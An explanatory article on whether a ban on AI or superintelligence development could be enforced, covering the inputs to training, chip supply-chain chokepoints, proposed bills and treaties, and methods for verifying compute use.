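# Can societies ban a technology that needs no scarce materials? The dispute over prohibiting AI development

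## What a ban would have to control

A uranium bomb requires enriched uranium, which few states can produce. Training an AI model requires methods, many of them published, along with data, computer chips, electricity and skilled people. The dispute over banning AI development grows out of this difference, because police or inspectors can enforce a ban only if they have something to look for and something to seize. People disagree about whether AI development offers either.

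In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons, and two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American one. Neither looked likely to pass. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The American bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). How either ban could be enforced depends on what goes into an AI model.

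### The five inputs

To train a model, a computer processes large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference.

The methods are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Anyone can copy a published paper at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites the US government's failed attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s as a warning about controlling algorithms. Companies can keep unpublished methods secret, but only until somebody leaks, steals or rediscovers them. OpenAI, for example, disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2.

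Data is just as easy to copy. Much of it comes from public websites. Developers also pay people to perform tasks or grade a model's answers, a business that Sastry and colleagues put at $5 billion in 2023. These paid datasets are also easy to copy once they are released or leaked.

Chips are different because while one developer is using a chip, nobody else can use the same computing power. That power and the chips that supply it are usually called "compute". A frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, takes a great deal of it. Three Berkeley professors estimate in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a training run well beyond today's frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

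Electricity cannot be copied either, but it is available almost everywhere. AI data centres drew about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to the Stanford figures in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. A government would struggle to withhold power only from AI developers, because the same grid serves hospitals and steelworks. Electricity use would mainly help an enforcer detect large computing clusters. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a common data-centre AI chip made by Nvidia, needs more than 25 megawatts, a load that is hard to hide from a utility.

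People pass on skill slowly, through teaching and practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who want a ban, estimates that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research that matters. That estimate may become outdated. AI systems already write a substantial fraction of the code at some large technology companies, and a developer who can run AI researchers on chips needs fewer human ones. To the extent that this happens, skill also becomes something people can copy, if they have the compute to run it.

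A ban would also have to control an output, the finished model, whose weights are a file. When a developer publishes the weights of a model, known as an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it without repeating the training. Sastry and colleagues see this as a serious weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons. Someone who obtains a bomb design still has to find the uranium, but obtaining a model's weights lets them skip training, the expensive step.

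### What makes an input controllable

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs. Outsiders can detect it, because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in a building the size of several football fields, with cooling and power to match. Its owner can withhold it, by refusing a customer or, in the crudest case, by pulling the plug. Inspectors can count it. And a handful of firms supply it. The team rated each input, and the trained model, on all four:

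| | Can outsiders detect it? | Can owners withhold it? | Can inspectors count it? | Is its supply concentrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Some of these judgements are debatable, but the broad pattern is hard to dispute. A dataset gives off no heat and doesn't appear on satellite images. Its owner can lock it away, but thousands of other sources may hold something similar. Algorithms are even harder to control, since a person can carry one in their head. Governments can count visas and payrolls, but they cannot readily measure who is good at research, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely they may watch people.

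The high marks for compute need some qualification. A state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who found it still would not know what its chips were computing. Chip counts are also imprecise. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip) by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that some 16 million of them were running. For China alone, two independent methods both gave about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats that number as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because it could not determine how many chips Chinese firms smuggle in or rent abroad. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would presumably produce better counts than journalists, but they would have poor data to start from.

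The input must also be necessary, because controlling it achieves nothing if developers can do without it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists compute's necessity first, ahead of the same four properties. The campaign group ControlAI wrote a similar test into a draft British law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill would let ministers regulate a resource only if it is measurable and an essential input to a process that materially contributes to superintelligence. Compute is the only resource they would have to put on the list of regulated resources.

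### Rare in nature, or hard to make

"Scarce" has two meanings in this dispute. Gold is scarce because little of it can be mined profitably, while advanced chips are scarce because very few organisations know how to make them. Enriched uranium is closer to chips, since its scarcity comes more from the difficulty of enrichment than from a shortage of ore.

The claim that AI needs no scarce materials is close to true for raw materials, with exceptions such as high-purity quartz, which comes from a handful of locations. It is much more doubtful for manufactured goods. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. It prints their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells, and ASML buys its mirrors from one German supplier, Zeiss. Each of these firms is a chokepoint, a supplier that the rest of the industry has to rely on.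 Ownership of the finished chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Scarcity that comes from difficult manufacturing can be reduced. The lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, but a rival state can decide to develop its own. Developers can also come to need fewer chips as algorithmic progress lets them reach the same capability with less compute. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that compute controls may determine when a capability becomes widely available, and to whom, but not whether it does. Manufactured scarcity does help an enforcer in one way, because a government can order a factory to stop production but cannot remove a natural deposit such as gold.

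### What makes a decision binding

A binding collective decision is a rule that a society or a group of states adopts and enforces even on members who would rather break it. States already have parliaments to pass such rules, police to investigate violations and courts to convict offenders. ControlAI's draft sets sentences of up to life in prison for individuals and fines for companies of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, courts would have to confiscate the weights, code and hardware involved and normally destroy them. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison, which they compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

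Penalties deter only people who expect to be caught, so ControlAI's draft requires the main suppliers of compute to keep a register of who gets how much and, as far as they know, for what purpose. All suppliers would have to report suspected offences. The draft also binds the Crown, so the government could not lawfully exempt a laboratory of its own. This matters because the state, unlike other developers, controls the police.

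No police force has authority over states. A government may sign a treaty in bad faith or change its mind after an election, and a government that never signs is not bound by it. When states do keep an agreement, they do so because of some mixture of verification, the threat of punishment and their own interest in preserving it.

Verification is how the parties check on one another. It detects and deters cheating, and it also lets an honest state prove that it is complying, which may be its most useful function between rivals. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Such suspicion could wreck an agreement even if both governments meant to comply.

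Inspection cannot stop a state that breaks the rules openly. Against such a state, Scher and colleagues propose export controls, diplomatic pressure and sanctions, with harsher measures in reserve. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, says more bluntly that signatories may have to use military force against a state determined to press ahead.

Self-interest can secure some of the same compliance with less effort. If a state would gain *G* from a hidden violation, would lose *L* through sanctions or the collapse of a valued agreement if the others found out, and faces a probability *p* of being found out, it can expect to benefit from cheating when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. Better monitoring raises *p*, and a longer future of mutual benefit raises *L*. The Berkeley professors writing in Mint use this reasoning when they call a pause a repeated game, in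 which the loss of future cooperation can outweigh an immediate gain. For superintelligence, *G* is the difficult term because it depends on what each government expects. A government that expects lasting dominance will set *G* so high that no plausible sanction outweighs it, while one that expects to lose control of the technology will set *G* below zero and need little inspection to comply.

### What a ban forbids

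A ban on use lets people build a system but forbids them to run or sell it. Most product regulation resembles this, but for AI such a ban would probably come too late. Running one copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it. Thieves can steal the weights, and a company can do damage with a model it never releases. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment cannot contain the most severe risks without rules on development.

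A ban on development requires someone to decide which projects would produce a banned system before that system exists. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is a lower bar than the usual meaning of the word, and read literally it might cover systems already on the market. ControlAI's draft is based on consequences instead. It would forbid any system able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Because testing for that ability would be dangerous, the draft makes it an offence to work deliberately on certain capabilities treated as warning signs, including skill at cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

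A ban on training runs above a computing threshold forbids something inspectors can measure in advance, so they don't have to guess what a model will be capable of. The usual measure is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24. This rule is precise and doesn't restrict small projects, but FLOP is only a proxy for danger. As methods improve, a run just under the limit produces a more capable model each year, and a specialised model can be dangerous even when trained with a small fraction of the permitted FLOP.

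Any of these bans can be permanent or temporary. A moratorium, or pause, is a ban meant to end when stated conditions are met. The American bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced development until a new federal agency has written its rules.

### How many violations a ban can survive

A ban on alcohol can reduce drinking even if thousands of illegal bars stay open, and its supporters judge it by how much people drink overall. A ban meant to prevent a single catastrophe could fail because of a single violation. Miotti, who supports a ban on superintelligence, makes this point in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that superintelligence developed anywhere threatens every nation.

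A ban is harder to maintain when more groups are able to break it. In a hypothetical case where 100 groups each independently have a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With five such groups it is about 5%, even though enforcement against each group is equally good. A scarce input helps a ban by reducing the number of groups that can try, which is why so much of the argument concerns chips.

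Still, a ban can tolerate some violations. Someone who trains a small model on one computer breaks a strict ban, probably unnoticed, but comes nowhere near superintelligence. Only violations large enough to reach superintelligence matter, and even these do no lasting harm if others can stop them in time. Breakout time is how long a violator would need to reach the forbidden capability after breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout time may be short under their plan, because it lets existing chips keep running. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more, but at a far higher cost. A ban that aims only to delay superintelligence can tolerate more failure, since each year gained has some value.

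Views on a ban fall into roughly four camps. Some hold that nobody can enforce one, because the methods are public and nothing in AI is scarce in the way that uranium or gold is. Advocates of compute control reply that advanced chips are scarce in the relevant sense, and that governments can practically control them through their few suppliers. Others think a ban could succeed without any scarce input, by influencing the people and organisations able to do the research. The fourth camp accepts that governments could enforce a ban but argues that the loss of liberty would be unacceptable.

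## The case that AI cannot be banned because its methods are public

People who think a ban on AI development impossible start from facts that few dispute. Free courses teach the methods, and anyone with an internet connection can download a capable model. They reason from there in five steps:

1. Researchers have published the knowledge needed to build capable AI, and nobody can recall it.
2. The other inputs are ordinary goods. Anyone can buy chips and electricity, or rent computing power by the hour.
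3. Forbidden work therefore looks the same as permitted work, since both use the same methods and the same machines.
4. Inspectors cannot pick out work that looks like everything around it, so violations go unseen.
5. A ban therefore binds only those willing to obey it, and leaves the field to everyone else.

The argument does not assume that AI is safe. Someone who is terrified of the technology can accept every step, and one of the first people to draw the contrast with nuclear materials was terrified of it.

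### One premise, two conclusions

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies he feared in the twenty-first: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. He wrote that building a nuclear weapon had required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical programmes had usually required large-scale activity. The new technologies would need no "large facilities or rare raw materials". Knowledge would be enough, and people can copy knowledge without mining or refining anything. Joy also warned that the products might copy themselves, so that one machine could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

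Joy concluded that humanity had to relinquish the most dangerous of these technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. As he tells it, the country saw that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. If that is right, ease of copying is a reason to stop early, because restraint can work before the first success but probably not after it. Joy thought compliance would be difficult but possible to verify. He wanted inspections like those designed for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt an ethical oath and be ready to blow the whistle. He accepted that people would lose some privacy and companies some of their secrets.

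Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued against any ban in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that AI is the opposite of a hard-to-find material like plutonium because it consists of "math and code". He said that thousands of free courses, books and papers explain how to build it, and that more working open-source versions appear every day. He argued that stopping its spread would require a world government to monitor every computer and send agents to seize chips, which would destroy the society the ban was meant to protect.

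Joy was writing about machines that did not yet exist but that he thought possible by about 2030, so there was still something to prevent. By the time Andreessen wrote, capable models were already free to download. Joy feared extinction, whereas Andreessen calls it a category error to suppose that AI might decide to kill people. The harm that remains for him is people using AI to commit crimes, which he thinks existing criminal law and AI-assisted defence can handle.

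The premise they share supports arguments both for and against a ban. If dangerous AI needs only common ingredients, a ban is harder to enforce, but more people can also do the damage it was meant to prevent. Whether to attempt a ban then depends on how bad the damage would be and how much intrusion people will tolerate, neither of which can be determined from the absence of rare materials.

Andreessen's argument also depends on treating AI as one thing. A criminal can use an ordinary model on ordinary hardware, so a ban meant to stop AI-assisted crime would have to reach every computer. A ban on superintelligence would need to reach that far only if an ordinary computer could produce it. Andreessen also imagines enforcers seizing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, which would make little sense if the technology were only maths and code.

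### What Joy's contemporaries answered

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real but argued in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that Joy's remedy was too broad. Nanotechnology, for instance, came from a trend towards smaller components in every industry, and countless separate projects were pursuing it. Outlawing the whole field would drive the work underground and leave only terrorists and other irresponsible people with the expertise.

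Kurzweil did accept narrow bans, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers could agree never to build machines that can replicate in the natural environment, and could design replicators that must fetch their instructions from a secure central server. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More adds a similar proposal from the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler for machines that stop working unless someone supplies an ingredient rarely found in nature. Both designs make the machines depend on a scarce input they would not otherwise need. But they restrain only the engineers who adopt them, and More expects less cautious developers to refuse.

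More put the chance of a worldwide ban at practically zero and thought a partial one worse than none, because it would restrain only responsible developers. His evidence was that states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. But this example weakens the contrast between AI and uranium, because if governments could not control a technology that does need rare materials, the lack of them is not what makes control fail. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already reached More's conclusion without mentioning materials. Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that every advance in automation brings such a military and economic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. So the last of the five steps, that a ban binds only the willing, can rest on rivalry alone, whether or not AI needs scarce materials.

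Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, disputed the inference from what people can do to what they will do. In the late 1990s, genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable. Then European campaigners put up legal and regulatory obstacles, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and consumers turned against the products. Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Another firm earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, but faced costs of hundreds of millions when it contaminated other crops. None of these setbacks came from a shortage of materials. They held the industry back only partly, though, since more than half the world's soybeans already contained spliced genes, as Joy notes in his essay. Such pressure also works better on companies that need customers than on secret military laboratories, which have none.

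### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Later writers used the contrast to argue against creating an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN secretary-general had both suggested the idea by the summer of 2023. Afina and Lewis (2023) replied in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, that nuclear inspectors benefit from a physical bottleneck. A bomb requires plutonium, highly enriched uranium or tritium in specific forms, so a state that cannot get them cannot build one. These materials also leave measurable signatures, so a routine inspection can reveal secret work from tiny traces.

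AI is mostly software and has uses everywhere, so Afina and Lewis think it is difficult and perhaps impossible to contain, especially once developers publish their models. They would prefer something like a drug regulator, with audits and staged release. They concede that training can require heavy investment and very powerful supercomputers, but set this aside because AI's applications are widespread. However, a technology can be widely used even if few can make it, as with a drug that is sold in every pharmacy but made in only a few plants.

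AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) deals more directly with hardware. It focuses on excludability, meaning how far anyone can restrict access to a resource. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. The members supply material for power stations and refuse it to states that want bombs. The article accepts that advanced chips come closest to such a good, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. It therefore treats control over chips as a temporary lead, which is a weaker claim than that AI has no scarce input.

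The same article raises a less familiar difficulty, which is that AI becomes more useful by degrees. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so the nonproliferation regime has a clear threshold to enforce. A model slightly behind the best, however, may serve for most military, commercial and criminal purposes. In that case, a cartel that controlled only the most advanced models would miss most of what worries governments. This is a strong objection to controlling AI in general but a much weaker one to banning superintelligence, because the article allows that a breakthrough there might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would again provide a clear threshold.

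The most recent and most sweeping version comes from Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, and that they are already doing so. He denies that they can restrain the development of more capable systems worldwide, partly because the IAEA exists only where there is something to inspect. He arranges three technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them:

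- *Nuclear weapons* are the easiest. They require enrichment plants, reactors and test sites, which satellites, seismic monitors and air sampling can pick up, and inspectors can take an inventory of the material.
- *Biological weapons* come next. A capable laboratory may be enough to make one, but firms that synthesise DNA can flag orders for dangerous sequences, and outsiders may notice large trials or a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own population.
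- *AI* comes last, with no sequence to flag and no trial to observe. A training run on rented computers looks like weather forecasting, and a finished model is a file that crosses borders in seconds.

Koonin writes that because the methods are published, a determined actor needs only "a credit card and a cloud account" to develop AI, and can now do so from a bedroom.

Koonin is more willing to see a chokepoint in biology than in AI. He counts DNA synthesis as a partial one because the companies can screen their orders, but cloud companies could similarly flag a request for 10,000 AI chips. His recommendations also assume more scarcity than his argument allows. He wants the United States to stay at the frontier and to secure the supply chains its AI capacity depends on, and neither aim would make much sense if anyone with a credit card could reach the frontier.

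*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, quantifies this claim. It rates each problem at 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 on five conditions: the number of actors, the harm they do one another, the pressure on each to compete, the collective loss and the difficulty of enforcement. The problem's index is the geometric mean of these ratings. Advanced AI gets the top rating for difficulty of enforcement, on the grounds that software can be copied and training can be hidden. Its index is (10^3 × 10^3 × 10^4 × 10^4 × 10^4)^(1/5), or about 3,981, compared with 1,000 for nuclear rivalry between states.

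The index's precision is illusory, since the ratings are judgements and the paper calls its base-10 scale somewhat arbitrary. The paper also gives enforcement the top rating, defined as structural impossibility, but suggests elsewhere that control of compute could make verification partly possible. Lowering that rating by one step gives an index of about 2,500, still well above the nuclear score. Most of the gap comes from the paper's judgement that AI has more competitors under greater pressure, and only part of it comes from software being copyable.

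Writers who contrast AI with technologies that need scarce materials use bomb materials as their example, and none of them uses gold. Bomb materials are hard to make, but so are advanced chips.

### How far a credit card goes

Koonin says that his subject is frontier training, but the model he describes on rented computers is a modest one, with 70 billion parameters, or weights. A rough calculation shows what it would take. Training requires about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, or word fragment, of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the total is

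6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

An H100 working at about 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run would take around 410,000 chip-hours, or 17 days on 1,000 chips. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the run would cost about $1 million. That is more than most credit cards allow, but thousands of companies could pay it, and Koonin is right that outsiders would be unlikely to notice. The run would also fall below the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Training the same model on ten times as much text would exceed that limit and cost about $10 million.

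Frontier training, by contrast, takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At the same assumed price, renting 10,000 chips for 100 days would cost $60 million, and renting 100,000 would cost $600 million. Very few suppliers have that many chips to rent, and any of them would know who the customer was. The gap has also been widening. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the compute used to train frontier models doubled roughly every six months for a decade, a millionfold increase.

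So some of the five steps are stronger than others. The claim about published knowledge is nearly true even at the frontier, where secrecy would give a ban very little extra time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have only the open-source community's knowledge, which is perhaps several months behind.

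The claim that the other inputs are ordinary goods holds for a purchase of one AI chip but not for 100,000, particularly since the chips' supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

Forbidden and permitted computing do resemble each other, but this matters most when inspectors have to stay outside the building. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Barnett describes a cruder fallback for governments that trust no monitoring device, in which the chips are switched off and a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would work even if nobody could distinguish a training run from the computation for a weather forecast. It would also stop all the useful work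 the chips were doing, so the resemblance makes a ban more disruptive but not impossible.

Hidden violations are a more serious problem when the violator is a state. A government can afford 100,000 chips and may own military sites that it will never open to foreigners. Barnett treats this as one way restraint could fail, since even a state with nothing to hide at those sites would struggle to prove it. But a state is very different from an individual working in a bedroom, and the difficulty has little to do with the methods being public, since governments have also concealed weapons programmes that used rare materials.

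The impossibility argument is strongest once a dangerous model exists, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Even the largest open models have weights of about a terabyte, which fit on a portable drive. If the owner of a dangerous model deleted every copy, nobody could prove it to a suspicious rival. Once such a model exists, an ordinary customer could do forbidden work with ordinary equipment, and might need only a credit card. The same would be true if methods improved until a single consumer chip could train such a model. Barnett concludes that governments that want the option of restraint have to prevent the training itself. Joy inferred something similar in 2000 from the ease of copying.

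## The case that advanced chips are the scarce input

In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train its GPT-6 Astra model. A developer who cannot get those chips can do little with published methods, just as a state without enriched uranium can do little with a bomb design. On this view, chips are even easier to control than uranium. A state can buy centrifuge parts from Western, Chinese or Russian suppliers, but some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company.

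### From mirrors to data centres

ASML builds only about 60 of its lithography machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Neither ASML nor Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, has a competitor. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the Berkeley professors in Mint, so a secret purchase would be difficult.

It is much harder to say how long a rival would need to replace these firms. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. A rival copying a working machine should be faster than its inventors were. But China has had strong reason to hurry since the United States and its allies cut it off from parts of the supply chain, and Fithian says it can still build only the second-best type of lithography machine and needs other components from abroad.

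TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculating, but Intel in the United States and SMIC in China can also make AI chips. Inspectors would therefore have to cover several companies. They would need to be inside the factories, because cutting off new lithography machines does not stop the ones already installed. A large new chip factory takes years to build and is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) think that nobody could secretly build one for frontier chips today, and that this will probably remain true for some years.

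An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. A packaging plant then joins the memory and the processor into one unit. TSMC dominates this work too, and no other company matches its scale or yield. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation. This difference is useful to an enforcer because closing the logic factories would also stop phone and laptop production, whereas a limit on packaging or memory would fall almost entirely on AI. New packaging or memory plants take several years to build.

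Designers are easier to replace. The same four companies design most AI chips, but within about a year after Nvidia paused its official exports to China, Huawei overtook it as the main source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cautions that rated speed may not reflect real performance. Data centres are even easier to replace, since many countries have the land, power and cooling to build one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts worldwide, not all of which do AI work.

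A developer might try to avoid the advanced-chip supply chain by wiring together hundreds of ordinary chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that these are a poor substitute, because slow connections and limited memory make each chip far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

### The chips already sold

Controlling factories restricts only new chips, and about 20 million H100-equivalents have already left the factories. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not show which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

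Someone would then have to find them from outside. The table below shows what a site of each size looks like, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It also gives a rough calculation of how long each site would take to perform 10^24 operations, the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The calculation assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
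|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Under 0.1 MW | Almost nothing | 5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers far too large for the building | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours |

According to a single analysis, satellites can reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Its software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A state that tried to conceal a site might hide even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site too small for satellites to detect could therefore exceed the proposed limit within weeks.

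Enforcement therefore has to rely mostly on paper trails. Fithian thinks these are good, because a business that buys $10 million of computers will report them to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. But a government has no such reason to declare the computers on its own military bases.

### A treaty that limits training runs

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and inspectors would check that they used only approved methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The treaty would also cap post-training, the further training that adapts or improves an existing model, at 10^23 FLOP.

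Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. This cap would make the limits on training easier to enforce, because at the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. An owner who obeyed the cap could therefore do little forbidden training, even in secret.

The treaty would let people keep running existing models, but its limit on training compute is lower than the amount used to train some models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could lawfully train a model from scratch with that much compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three other proposals with strict limits, one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training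 would be dangerous. They choose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

To enforce the treaty, police and intelligence agencies would first look for existing chips, using sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections. Owners would then have to move all but the smallest clusters into monitored sites, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to those sites. Scher and colleagues argue that the old chips are worth finding even though new production will soon far outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous model could still train one however many chips other people buy.

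The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could check on the other with its own intelligence services. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a track record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI and governments had dealt with other dangers such as misuse.

### How to tell what a chip is doing

Because the treaty lets monitored chips run finished models, inspectors have to distinguish running a model from training one. At first they would have constant physical access to the chips. Later they might rely on tamper-resistant features in the chips or on devices attached to the network.

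One approach would hinder training while still letting chips answer users' questions. During training, chips in different racks must keep exchanging large updates to the model's weights, whereas a rack that answers questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could remove the fast network between racks and limit each rack's remaining connection to, say, 10 megabytes a second. Sending a full update for a model with a trillion weights would then take more than a day.

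A cheat could compress the updates and send them less often. The developers of the Covenant-72B model compressed theirs 146-fold and sent them once every 30 training steps. If the same method worked for a trillion-weight model, and each step took 10 seconds, the network limit would slow training only about tenfold. Nobody has shown that the method would work so well at that scale, but inspectors could not safely assume it wouldn't.

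Inspectors could also record what enters and leaves each rack and rerun a random sample of the work on separate machines. If they rerun a fraction *s* of all computations, a cheat who runs *k* forbidden ones escapes detection with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. If they rerun one computation in 1,000, a cheat who runs 1,000 forbidden computations has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one who runs 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. A large training run would need many more than 5,000, provided that inspectors limit how much work can count as one computation.

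However, inspectors need access to the model to rerun the work, and doing so on a rival's machine could leak trade secrets and users' private messages. Cryptographic proofs might let inspectors check the work without seeing the model, but they still take a lot of computation to produce. Inspectors could also wipe each rack's memory regularly to keep a half-trained model from building up there, but an early test took about a day and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. The method's designers hope to cut the time to under an hour by keeping storage drives outside the racks.

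*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, is not enough. An inspector could confirm both figures and still know little about what the developer had made.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of the policy they would like governments to follow. The plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. At first, companies can keep training frontier models in audited data centres, below a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. In 2035 the two countries pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts and use the AI systems they have to work on making more advanced AI safe.

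Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a deal between two countries that is meant to hold even if each expects the other to cheat. Chip companies may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries watch the factories. Owners move existing chips to sites that both governments can inspect. The planners estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the power demands of large sites. They calculate that a state secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

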